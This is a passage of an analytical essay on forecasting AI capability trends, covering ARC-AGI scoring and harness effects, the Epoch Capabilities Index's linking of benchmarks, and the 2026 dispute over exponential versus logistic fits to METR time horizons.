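The main difference is what the model can remember. The Standard harness keeps only the notes in the model's visible replies from one move to the next and discards its private reasoning. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) adds that the official harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. As a result, the model had to work out much of the game again at every turn. The Provider Adapter preserves the private reasoning and summarises long histories instead of cutting them off.

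OpenAI had tested these two changes in July on GPT-5.6 Sol, whose score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. With Astra, the adapter also cost less at every level of reasoning effort.

ARC Prize treats the Standard score as the fair comparison between companies because every model gets the same interface. The adapter score measures what a model can do with the memory features its developer built for it. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports the objection that rivals have no access to OpenAI's adapter. By December, however, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had scored 97.5% with its own adapter, compared with 49.8% on the Standard harness.

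Either series can show progress, but comparing a score from one with a score from the other exaggerates it. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored on the Standard harness. That is a gain of 9.4 in log-odds, whereas the gain on the Standard harness alone, from 7.8% to 62.7%, is 3.0.

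### What scores near the floor can hide

Suppose five successive models take a 100-puzzle test, and each has ten times the odds of solving a puzzle that its predecessor had. Their log-odds rise by a steady 2.3 per model:

| Model | True success rate | Expected number solved | Chance of solving none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.01 | 99% |
| 2 | 0.1% | 0.1 | 90% |
| 3 | 1% | 1 | 37% |
| 4 | 9% | 9 | under 0.01% |
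| 5 | 50% | 50 | practically zero |

There is about a one-in-three chance that the first three models all score zero, as they would if there had been no progress. The fourth model shows the first clear improvement, and the fifth is already at the midpoint. Finer scoring, like the measures that smoothed out some jumps on BIG-bench, could reveal the earlier gains that a tracker misses when it records only solved puzzles.

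The scoring of ARC-AGI-3 hides even more. If a person needs h actions to complete a level and the model needs a, the model's score for that level is

(h/a)²

with a cap slightly above human efficiency. ARC Prize stops the model once it has used five times the typical human number of actions. In a game with five levels, the levels count for 1/15, 2/15, 3/15, 4/15 and 5/15 of the score.

A model that completed every level of every game but took five times as many actions as a person would score only 4%, and with slightly more actions it would score zero. A model that completed only the first level of each game, also at five times the human number of actions, would score 0.27%. At launch, GPT-5.4 scored 0.20% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.40%. A score below 1% therefore can't show whether a model can't play at all or plays inefficiently. Because of the squaring, halving the number of actions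 on a level quadruples its score, which also makes the later rise steeper.

### What was visible before each rise

Contest results before o3 already suggested that existing methods could solve many of the puzzles. The best single entry in 2020 solved 20% of the private set, but the entries together solved 49%, all with some form of brute-force search. The low scores of the next few years therefore partly reflected the difficulty of combining existing programs, and no single entry passed 49% until 2024.

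The general models' scores were a later but stronger signal. GPT-4o solved 5 of the 100 semi-private puzzles, and four months later o1-preview, an early reasoning model, solved 18. If the log-odds had kept rising at that pace, a model would have scored about 41% in late December. Because so few answers were correct, sampling error alone widens that estimate to a range of roughly 18% to 69%. The cheaper o3 run scored 75.7%, just above that range. A forecaster could have used this evidence to predict a large rise, but not a precise score.

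The first ARC-AGI-2 scores were less informative, because 3.0% on a set of 120 puzzles is three or four correct answers. The history of ARC-AGI-1 was a better guide. That benchmark had the same format, and general models' scores on it had just risen from 5% to over 75% in seven months.

Two months before scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were both scoring below 1%, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*, which covers ARC Prize's study of 160 of their runs. But the foundation's own paper contained a hint of the rise. In a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without a special harness and 97.1% with one. In another game, it scored 0.0% either way. The model could already play at least one of the games well with a suitable harness, although its official score was near zero.

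### Predictions and their outcomes

Chollet and colleagues described the state of the test on 5 December 2024, two weeks before o3's results appeared. Their report and ARC Prize's later posts contain several predictions, and OpenAI's July 2026 analysis implied another:

| Prediction or claim | Outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024: five months of contest failure are "strong evidence that the solution does not yet exist" | o3 passed the 85% target that month, though far outside the contest's cost limits | Wrong, except for cheap systems |
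| December 2024: all leading systems will adopt program synthesis and related search methods within 12 to 24 months | Reasoning models spread quickly, and o3 seemed to search for solutions while answering | Broadly right |
| December 2024: 85% might take 100 million programs per puzzle and cost millions of dollars | o3 scored 87.5% for about $456,000, using a different method | Too pessimistic about cost |
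| December 2024: ARC-AGI-2 could hold o3 below 30% | The released o3, a different version, scored 3.0% | Right, with a wide margin |
| Before March 2026: AI will need many more actions than people, even in games it can solve | With the adapter, Astra needed fewer than the typical person on 96% of levels | Wrong |
| July 2026: harness settings explain much of the low ARC-AGI-3 scores | Astra gained 37 points with the adapter, but had also improved greatly without it | Partly right |

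ARC Prize was better at predicting which methods would matter, and that its next test would be hard, than at predicting how long a test would stay hard. In its review of the 2025 contest, it expected that "refinement loops", in which a system repeatedly improves its own answer, would advance AI reasoning in 2026. That was probably right, but the prediction included no score or date, so it would have been difficult to prove wrong.

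### Competing explanations for the rises

The best-supported explanation for the rapid rise on ARC-AGI-1 is test-time reasoning, in which a model works through many intermediate steps before it answers. Before that, four years of larger language models had raised the score only from 0% to 5%. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that models without such reasoning still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026, so bigger models and more training data were not enough.

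The arrival of reasoning models can't explain the timing of the later rises. These models already existed when the second and third versions of ARC-AGI came out, and scores on those versions also started near zero. Improvements to the models may explain much of the later progress.

Higher spending per task contributed less to the rise in scores than o3's most expensive run suggests. Using 172 times as much compute raised o3's score from 75.7% to 87.5%, a gain of 0.36 in log-odds for each tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, going from o1-preview's 18% to 75.7% would have required more than ten million times as much compute. This comparison is rough because extra compute may help more at lower scores. On ARC-AGI-2, the winning contest score rose from 24% to 91% in a year, and the winning programs in both years could run offline. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search,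 Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger report that a program with no neural network scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at a cost of $0.000035 per puzzle.

Targeted training probably helped as well. OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained the o3 preview on 75% of the public training puzzles, and ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training when it published the results. Later, Google's Gemini 3 used ARC's numbering of the colours in its reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the numbering. ARC Prize concluded that leading models had seen enough similar puzzles, accidentally or by design, to do well on the first two versions while adapting less to each new puzzle. It deliberately made the private games of ARC-AGI-3 different from the public ones, so targeted training is a less likely explanation for gains on that version, though still a possible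 one.

Steady growth in ability would also produce a sudden rise in scores if the tasks lay in a narrow band of difficulty. For ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize aimed to reject levels that random play solves more than once in 10,000 attempts, and games that fewer than two of ten people complete. These rules narrow the range of difficulty by removing many of the easiest and hardest tasks. ARC Prize also observed that once a leading model understands a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person, so its score on that game can jump from near zero to near the maximum. Epoch AI's fitted curve for ARC-AGI, which is much steeper than the one for WeirdML, is also consistent with this explanation.

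The total scores cannot show how much each cause contributed, because fast growth in ability and a narrow range of puzzle difficulty produce the same steep curve. Results on individual puzzles would help separate the causes, as would testing old and new models with the same harness and the same amount of ARC-specific training.

### Successors that restart near zero

The best score on the newest version fell from 87.5% in December 2024 to 3.0% the following May, though no system had gotten worse. An average over all versions would also drop whenever a new one appeared. Each version therefore needs its own curve. The low starting scores are partly a design choice, since ARC Prize looks for tasks that are easy for people and hard for current AI systems.

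Systems also seem to be reaching high scores sooner on each new version. They took five years to pass 85% on the first and at most 16 months on the second. On the third, the best Standard score was 81.2% after a little over eight months. AI progress may have accelerated, but the later versions may also have started closer to what systems could already do. If ability grew steadily by one level a month, systems would take five years to reach tasks 60 levels ahead and eight months to reach tasks eight levels ahead.

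The launch scores can't distinguish between these cases, because systems score close to zero on both tests. According to Faisal, the foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require inventing new ideas. If the first models score near zero, that alone won't show whether the test will last months or years.

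## The Epoch Capabilities Index: joining many S-curves on one scale

Each version of ARC-AGI has its own S-curve, which covers only the months or years between near-zero and near-perfect scores. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) joins many such curves by combining results from dozens of benchmarks into one capability score per model. The scale has no maximum, so the best score can keep rising after any one test saturates. If that score rises in a straight line, it should be much easier to extrapolate than part of an S-curve.

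### Where the scores come from

The index draws on Epoch AI's Benchmarking Hub, a tracker that combines results from developers, outside testers and Epoch AI's own runs. Epoch AI launched the index in October 2025, using a method it had developed with researchers at Google DeepMind.

Ho and colleagues describe the method and its data. Epoch AI used a consistent setup to run five of the benchmarks itself, including GPQA Diamond and SWE-bench Verified. Scores on the rest came from outside sources, which often test different models in different ways. When a model had several scores under different settings, the researchers kept the highest. They left out systems with software built for a single benchmark, because these rarely have scores on any others.

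This gave them 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks. About four-fifths of the 6,802 possible scores were missing. The researchers dropped any model with fewer than four scores, and the public index uses the same minimum.

### Linking two tests through the models they share

The method uses the logistic model described earlier, with capability C, difficulty D and slope α. In log-odds, with scores running from 0 to 1, it is

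ln(S / (1 − S)) = α(C − D)

Suppose models P and Q have scores on both an older test and a newer one, and model R has a score only on the newer one. We set the older test's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1.

| Model | Older test | Newer test | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 73% | 5% | 1 |
| Q | 88% | 27% | 2 |
| R | not tested | 73% | 3 |

On the older test, the log-odds equal the capability, so P's capability is 1 and Q's is 2. On the newer test, their log-odds are about −3 and −1. One unit of capability therefore adds 2 to the log-odds, so the newer test has a slope of 2. Q's capability is half a unit below the level that would score 50%, so the test's difficulty is 2.5. R's log-odds on the newer test are +1, so its capability is half a unit above that difficulty, at 3.

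R would score about 95% on the older test, only 7 points more than Q. On the newer test, the gap between them is 46 points. On the linked scale, the step from Q to R equals the step from P to Q, although the two steps would not look equal on either test alone.

Real scores are noisy and inconsistent, so Ho and colleagues use a program that adjusts all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together to minimize the squared differences between predicted and reported scores. A mild penalty discourages extreme values. The program does not use release dates or training compute, so the fit does not force capability to rise steadily over time.

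As in any item response model, shifting or stretching the whole scale leaves the predicted scores unchanged, so someone has to choose its zero and unit. Ho and colleagues set them by giving WinoGrande, a test of common-sense language understanding, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The public index instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. On the paper's scale, these models score 1.81 and 2.65, so one unit there equals about 24 index points. Because the zero is arbitrary, a score of 150 does not mean 15% more capability than 130.

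### How well one number predicts many scores

The fitted model explains an average of 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results, and 81% on those with more than 40. Ho and colleagues also compared the capability numbers with the logarithm of METR's time horizons, which were not used in the fit. A line fitted to about 60% of the models predicted the others with an R² of 0.85, while the median R² for single benchmarks was 0.62.

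Developers can train models for particular tests, so the researchers compared capabilities estimated from two sets of recent benchmarks. The first set contained tests on which at least one leading laboratory had published a score, and the second contained tests on which none had. Estimated capabilities were 0.12 units higher on the first set, equivalent to two or three months of progress, but chance could easily produce a gap of that size. The check is fairly weak, because publishing a score is only a rough sign that a laboratory has trained for a test.

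### The index from GPT-4 to late 2026

These are some of the values that Epoch AI used in an analysis of data from 1 September 2026:

| Model | Release | Index | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 128.8 | 124.2–130.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 | fixed |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | 133.0–138.0 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
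| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | fixed |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 153.0–157.2 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |

Epoch AI fitted separate straight lines to the scores of record-setting reasoning models and record-setting non-reasoning models. The reasoning models have gained 14 points a year since September 2024, while the non-reasoning models gained 6 points a year between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5.

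Only models that set a record on release count towards these lines. Claude Fable 5 still held the record on 1 September 2026, when the line for reasoning models had risen to 165. The time since the last record doesn't affect the fit until another model sets one, so the line can overstate the current frontier during a pause.

Later values are harder to compare. Globaia, a website that charts Epoch AI's data, puts the best model at 174 and GPT-4 at 122, four points below the figure in the table. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the index moved to a Bayesian model on 4 November 2026 to get better-justified uncertainty estimates, which may account for the difference. The September line predicted 170 for the start of 2027, with a 90% interval from 166 to 176. A score of 174 falls inside that interval, but this is weak confirmation if the scale has shifted.

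### Forecasts and their errors

In their 2025 paper, Ho and colleagues found that the capability of the best models was rising by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. They projected that it would reach about 4.4 units by October 2028, compared with 2.65 for GPT-5. The projection has been close so far. Their rate equals about 13 index points a year, which would raise the best score from GPT-5's 150 to 161 by June 2026. Claude Fable 5 reached 162.5 that month.

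The method would have done worse a year earlier. The researchers fitted a line to data up to the start of September 2024, a cutoff they deliberately placed just before reasoning models arrived, and the line underestimated the following year's progress. They call the underestimate slight, but it grew when they included sparse data from before 2023, which lowered the estimated pace to 0.42 units a year.

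The public index illustrates how large a forecasting error a change of pace can cause. Extending the line for models without reasoning to August 2025 gives 138, but GPT-5 scored 150, a gap of about ten months of progress at the newer pace. A capability scale removes the problem of the ceiling, but a forecaster still has to guess whether the growth rate will change.

### Testing for an acceleration

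Ho and colleagues tested how soon their method would detect such a change. They simulated models whose capability grew steadily until 2027 and then grew twice as fast, while new benchmarks kept getting harder at the old pace. They scored each model on a random quarter of the benchmarks, estimated capabilities from the scores, and fitted a line with one bend. They counted an acceleration as detected if the slope after the bend exceeded the earlier slope by a set factor.

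With moderate noise, the method found a doubling within two to three months. It also raised many false alarms. When the simulated models had not accelerated at all, it reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that progress has doubled in speed, and that the method would catch every real doubling. An alarm would raise that chance only to about 40%:

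0.20 / (0.20 + 0.80 × 0.38) ≈ 0.40

The simulations were also kind to the method because every artificial benchmark followed the logistic formula exactly.

In the real data, the best-fitting bend came in April 2024. The pace was 0.352 units a year (roughly 8 index points) before it and 0.689 units a year (roughly 16 points) after it. The ratio is 1.95, just short of the researchers' threshold of 2.

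Reasoning models could still have caused the bend, even though its estimated date of April 2024 is five months before OpenAI released its first ones. They also brought a sudden jump in level, and a fit that allows a bend but no jump would tend to date the bend too early. In Epoch AI's later analysis, the two lines are almost 5 points apart in September 2024, and they cross only if one extends the steeper line back to February.

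Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined the question more thoroughly, using four measures:

- the ECI, with GPT-3.5 added to extend it back to March 2022
- the logarithm of METR's time horizon
- an index built from answers to individual questions on several mathematics tests
- a similar index for WeirdML, the test of unusual machine-learning problems

For each measure, the analysts compared eight growth curves, including a single straight line, separate lines for reasoning and other models, an exponential, and a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. They fitted each curve to the early data, measured its errors on later models, then added one more data point and repeated the process. The main comparison used errors up to six months ahead. This is a better test than how closely each curve fits all the data, because a flexible curve can match the past and still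 forecast badly.

Fitting separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best predictions on the first three measures. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so Epoch AI concluded that progress had sped up but could not tell which curve it followed. The two-line fit also relies on hindsight, since nobody could have fitted a line to reasoning models before a few of them existed.

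WeirdML showed no acceleration, possibly because it allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not focused on in training. It also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a change of pace hard to detect. The three measures that did show acceleration consist mainly of mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers automatically, so developers can train models by trial and error. Epoch AI warns that progress on other kinds of work may not have accelerated as much.

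### Predicting a FrontierMath score from the trend

The case for the index is that it lets a forecaster estimate a benchmark's S-curve from more than one short series of records. Scores on all the benchmarks show how fast capability is growing, and results from models of different strength show a particular test's difficulty and slope.

FrontierMath Tier 4 provides a test case. As The Decoder reported in June 2026, GPT-5.5 scored about 75% on the corrected problems and Claude Fable 5 scored 88%. Their index values were 158.67 and 162.48. The log-odds therefore rose by 0.89 over 3.81 index points:

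α = 0.89 / 3.81 ≈ 0.235 per point

D = 158.67 − 1.10 / 0.235 ≈ 154.0

The 1.10 in the second line is the log-odds of 75%. A model at 154 should solve half the problems. Epoch AI's line, which it fitted to records up to June, reaches 165.3 on 3 September 2026. The predicted score for that date is

S = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.235 × (165.3 − 154.0))) ≈ 93%

The 90% interval around the line, from 162.0 to 170.8, corresponds to scores from 87% to 98%. GPT-6 Astra launched on 3 September with a score of 97.6%, according to the AI newsletter Latent Space. That is near the top of the range, but on a set of 41 problems it is less than two problems above the central forecast.

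Near the ceiling, predicted dates are much less certain than predicted scores. The same line reaches 97.6% only in late December, almost four months after Astra did. If GPT-5.5 had solved two more problems, the predicted score for September would fall by less than 2 points, but the predicted date for 97.6% would move to spring 2027. Both calculations assume that no faulty problems remain.

Faulty problems would have ruined an earlier forecast. The LessWrong post *a benchmark is a sensor* estimated that a model would score 50% on Tier 4 at an index value of 161.6 and 95% at 176. These estimates fit results on the original problems fairly well, since they imply a score of 35% for GPT-5.4 Pro, which scored 38%. Combined with the same straight-line capability trend, they predict a score of 68% in September 2026 and 95% in June 2027. The trend would have been about right, but the difficulty estimate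 came from a test on which many correct answers were marked wrong.

### What a single number leaves out

A model can do better or worse on a particular benchmark than its overall capability suggests. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which tests models on images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues cite Greg Burnham's earlier analysis of nearly the same data, in which he found a second dimension that he called "Claudiness", meaning strong programming combined with weaker vision and mathematics.

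They argue that one number still predicts most scores well. That is a good reason to use it for broad trends, but differences between laboratories can distort a forecast for a single test. The FrontierMath example estimates the test's slope from one OpenAI model and one Anthropic model. If Claude Fable 5 is unusually good at mathematics for its index value, the estimated slope is too steep. Ho and colleagues advise checking for this problem and suggest that extrapolating the benchmark's own scores may sometimes work better.

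High index scores also don't guarantee good work outside benchmarks. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its staff's work. None met its standard for an employee, not even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two models at the top of the index.

### Weak links between tests

Suppose P had never taken the newer test in the earlier example, leaving Q as the only link. Q's score of 27% implies that α(2 − D) is −1, but many combinations of slope and difficulty satisfy that. For example, the data would fit perfectly with either a slope of 2 and a difficulty of 2.5, which gives R a capability of 3, or a slope of 1 and a difficulty of 3, which gives R a capability of 4.

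A second link helps only if its score is informative. If the newer test has 50 questions, P's 5% amounts to two or three correct answers. One correct answer would give an estimated slope of 2.9 and put R at 2.7, while three would give a slope of about 1.75 and put R at 3.1. Scores close to 100% on the older test cause the same problem.

Ho and colleagues think their estimates for the newest and hardest tests are probably too high for this reason, since most models still score near the floor on them. The index is therefore least helpful for tests that nobody has begun to solve, which is where forecasters most need it. Its estimates are more reliable for established tests. Changing the minimum number of benchmarks a model must have taken made little difference to most capability estimates, although a lower minimum produced more outliers. Changing the benchmark that fixes the scale also had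 little effect.

Coverage is uneven too. In a discussion of Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a team member explained that the team prioritizes leading models and has patchier results for small ones. According to the online guide *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic's internal version of the index covers about 300 models and hundreds of tests, but too few results connect it to the public data to compare the two sets of scores directly.

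### The choice of tests and the shape of the trend

Epoch AI prefers benchmarks that are widely used, economically relevant and not yet saturated. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their collection of benchmarks probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. They also point out that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight without adding any questions.

To test how much the choice of benchmarks affected the result, they repeated the fit 100 times with random subsets. The median pace was 0.54 units a year, and 95% of the results fell between 0.43 and 0.64, so the upward trend doesn't seem to depend on a small group of benchmarks. But this test can't detect a bias in the whole collection, because every subset comes from it.

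The timing of new tests could produce such a bias. Ho and colleagues found the bend at April 2024, and more than half of the benchmarks they list date from then or later. Many of the new tests measure programming or multi-step reasoning, which developers were working hard to improve. Adding them may have shifted the index towards the skills improving fastest.

Errors in the estimated slopes could also create a false acceleration. In the example with P, Q and R, capability rises by one unit at each step. If the fit gave the newer test a slope of 1 instead of 2 and placed R at 4, the second step would look twice as large as the first, so steady progress would appear to speed up where the two tests join.

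Epoch AI's other measures only partly answer this objection. The mathematics index uses individual questions, which avoids reducing each benchmark to one score, but it also joins a test from 2021 to tests released from late 2024 onwards. WeirdML uses one kind of task throughout and shows no acceleration, as one would expect if the bend came from joining different tests. But that result is equally consistent with Epoch AI's explanation that developers had not trained models for WeirdML's conditions. Running many older and newer models on the same wide range of questions would help decide between the two explanations.

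### Capability has no natural vertical axis

A more basic problem, even with a perfect set of tests, is that no theory defines equal differences in AI capability the way physical theory defines equal differences in temperature. Because the index is built on the assumption that all benchmarks have logistic curves, a ten-point gain multiplies a model's odds of success on a given test by the same factor, whatever the model's starting score. That doesn't show that the gain from 140 to 150 is as large as the gain from 150 to 160 in any other sense.

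The choice of curve can change the apparent pace of progress. Suppose three models, released a year apart, score 50%, 73% and 95% on a test. With a logistic curve, capability rises by 1.0 in the first year and 1.95 in the second, so the pace seems to almost double. With a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, the gains are 23 and 22 points, so the pace looks steady.

Ho and colleagues fitted both curves to their data. The curves did about equally well in cross-validation, with an R² of 0.864 for the logistic and 0.868 for the clipped line, although the logistic had the better AIC by 18 points. The choice should matter less with many overlapping tests than in this example, because the two curves nearly agree in the middle of each test, where scores are most informative. An acceleration that appeared with both curves would still be more convincing than one that appeared with only one.

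In the version of the index with older data, GPT-4 scores about 0.6 units above an early GPT-3 model, and GPT-5 scores about 1.0 above GPT-4, yet many people found the second step less impressive. Ho and colleagues suggest that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the change feel gradual, or that sparse data made the older estimates unreliable. Because capability has no natural unit, we can't determine which step was larger from either the index or people's impressions.

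Claims about how models rank are safer. A model that beats another on nearly every test will rank higher on any sensible scale. Forecasts of test scores don't need a natural unit either, but they need the trend to continue. Stretching the upper part of the index would leave the predicted scores of existing models unchanged, but a straight line extended on the new scale would give different dates for future scores. The reason to extend the line on Epoch AI's scale is that progress there has been close to linear, but for reasoning models that record covered only 21 months when Epoch AI fitted the line.

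## METR's time horizon: the 2026 dispute over exponential and logistic fits

Epoch AI's index has no natural unit, so a ten-point gain doesn't show how much more useful a model has become. The research organisation METR instead measures ability in human working time. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that METR expects the model to complete in half of its attempts. The horizon has no maximum, and on METR's chart it has grown roughly exponentially since 2019. In February 2026, three researchers at the University of Pennsylvania argued that an S-curve fitted the same data better and that its midpoint had already passed.

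### From task results to a time horizon

METR's test suite, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest almost 30 hours. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks, times them, and uses the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that 29% of the tasks have no usable human times, so METR relies on an expert's estimate of their length. An AI model attempts each task several times, and a program marks every attempt as a pass or a fail.

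METR fits a logistic curve to each model's results separately:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here p is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person t minutes, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. This is the item response formula with the logarithm of task length in place of difficulty, except that the slope varies by model rather than by task. Setting p to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon, h·(1/4)^(1/β).

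For a model with a 50% horizon of 60 minutes and a β of 0.6, the formula gives a 75% chance of success on a ten-minute task, a 30% chance on a four-hour task, and an 80% horizon of six minutes. These chances are averages over tasks of the same length, which can differ a lot in difficulty. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours. It always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that were 90 minutes to three hours long, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

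### Two different curves

Release dates play no part in that calculation. METR brings them in afterwards, when it plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against the date and fits a straight line:

ln h = a + b·d

where d is the release date. A straight line in ln h is an exponential in h, with a doubling time of ln(2)/b. The logistic curve for each model describes how success depends on task length, and it would be there whether progress over the years was speeding up or had stopped. The dispute is about the shape of the curve that runs through the horizons over time.

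*How to game the METR plot*, a LessWrong post from December 2025, suggested that the exponential trend followed almost automatically from the logistic fit. A METR employee replied that replacing the logistic with a cruder curve still gave an exponential trend. The employee attributed the trend to task lengths in the suite being spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale and models' overall scores rising at a roughly steady rate. After another reader got a similar trend without assuming any particular curve, the post's author began to think the logistic fit didn't matter.

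The horizon's unbounded scale comes from stretching the upper part of a bounded score, much as log-odds do. One commenter in the exchange gave overall scores of 66% for o3, 70% for GPT-5 and 75% for Claude Opus 4.5. METR's original horizons for these models were 94, 138 and 289 minutes, so a nine-point rise in score corresponded to a threefold increase in the horizon.

Nguyen and Fithian fitted an item response model to METR's data and found that its ability estimates, once rescaled, nearly matched the logarithms of METR's horizons. Exponential growth in the horizon is therefore close to steady growth in ability. Gregory Lewis argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (2026) that METR's steep chart and Epoch AI's straight one show essentially the same thing. If horizons had stopped rising, however, the line would be flat on both charts.

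METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives these doubling times for the original suite of 170 tasks and the newer one:

| Models released | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The newer suite's figure for the whole period uses the old results for the earliest models. A single exponential would have the same doubling time in every row. The shorter times for recent models suggest that growth has accelerated, as Epoch AI also found. The new suite also steepened the line without any change in the models, because it raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% and lowered those of two GPT-4 versions by 35% and 57%.

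### A sigmoid with its midpoint in June 2025

Haosen Ge, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani argue the opposing case in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (9 February 2026). They fitted a logistic curve to the horizons, in minutes, of the 15 models that METR had labelled state of the art, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection point fell on 6 June 2025. METR's paper had mentioned a sigmoid fit with an inflection point far in the future and treated this as a reason to rule out an early plateau.

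They also fitted a model with two parts, one for the ability of the underlying language model and one for reasoning:

h = γ₁ · b(d) · (1 + γ₂ · r(d))

The function b describes base ability at release date d, r describes reasoning ability, and γ₁ and γ₂ are constants. For models without reasoning, r is zero. Ge and colleagues tried sigmoids, exponentials and flexible splines for b and r. The sigmoid fit puts the inflection point for base ability at 21 November 2024 and the one for reasoning ability at 6 June 2026.

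Their table compares the mean squared error of five fits. The last column here takes the square root, which gives a typical miss in minutes:

| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|
| Single sigmoid | 27.37 | 5 minutes |
| Two parts, sigmoids | 203.69 | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential | 339.93 | 18 minutes |
| Two parts, splines | 511.80 | 23 minutes |
| Two parts, exponentials | 2,874.67 | 54 minutes |

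Ge and colleagues write that their goal is "not to establish a rigorous forecast of our own", and they call continued exponential improvement plausible. They also point out that they measured every error on the data used for fitting, and that their two-part models have more parameters than METR's line. They are less cautious in the abstract, where they write that the data does not support exponential growth, and in the conclusion, where they describe progress as plateauing or possibly linear.

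### Squared minutes and squared log-minutes

The single sigmoid had a large advantage in that table because it was the only one of the five that the researchers fitted by minimising squared error in minutes. METR's line minimises squared error in the logarithm of the horizon, and the two-part models maximise the probability of the individual task results. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the comparison unfair.

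In the bottom row of the table, the two-part exponential's error is more than eight times METR's because it was fitted to a different criterion. It could have matched METR's error, since it reduces to an ordinary exponential like METR's when γ₂ is close to zero.

Squared error in minutes favours a different curve from squared error in log-minutes because it gives much more weight to models with long time horizons. METR's original estimates were 5.4 minutes for GPT-4 and 173 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. If a curve predicts half the correct value for each, the squared error in minutes is about 7 for GPT-4 and 7,500 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, while the squared error in log-minutes is 0.48 for both. The models from 2019 to 2023 can therefore have almost no effect on a fit in minutes, and the three-parameter single sigmoid depends mainly on five models released in 2025.

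The logistic curve fits the early models poorly. It reaches half its ceiling in June 2025, and METR's estimates on either side of that month were 94 minutes for o3 in April and 109 for Grok 4 in July. Because the curve misses by only about 5 minutes on average, its ceiling must be around 200 minutes. It also needs a steepness of roughly 3.5 a year to climb from near 56 minutes in February 2025 to near 173 in November. Extended backwards, that curve gives GPT-4 a horizon of about five seconds, compared with METR's estimate of five minutes, and GPT-2 a horizon of far less than a thousandth of a second, compared with METR's estimate of two seconds.

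Errors in the logarithm are probably the better criterion here, because the uncertainty in METR's estimates grows with the estimates. The 95% intervals are 2.5 to 10.3 minutes for GPT-4 and 68 to 281 minutes for GPT-5, each about a factor of two either way. A five-minute error is therefore large for GPT-4 but negligible for GPT-5. Someone who only wants to know whether growth has slowed in the past year may still prefer to weight the newest models heavily, but that leaves very few points, each with a wide interval.

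METR gives a related reason for not using a logistic trend. It says it has seen no sign of slowing, and that early data barely constrain the ceiling of a logistic curve. The second point weakens the case for both the logistic and the exponential fit, because the data can neither locate a ceiling nor rule out a nearby one.

### The models that came next

The 15 models did not include Claude Opus 4.5, which METR had added to its tracker on 19 December 2025, seven weeks before the date on the paper. METR estimated its horizon at 289 minutes on the same suite of tasks, well above the curve's ceiling of about 200 minutes. But the 95% interval ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes, so this result alone couldn't refute the curve.

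Claude Opus 4.6, released in early February 2026, is a stronger test. METR first estimated its horizon at 14 and a half hours, then corrected this in March to 11 hours 59 minutes. The next table compares the corrected figure with the horizons that several curves imply for February 2026. The exponentials start from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon of about one hour in February 2025.

| Curve | Horizon implied for early February 2026 |
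|---|---|
| Single sigmoid, as reconstructed above | about 3.1 hours |
| Exponential, doubling every 196 days | 3.4 hours |
| Exponential, doubling every 131 days | 6.2 hours |
| Exponential, doubling every 89 days | 14.8 hours |
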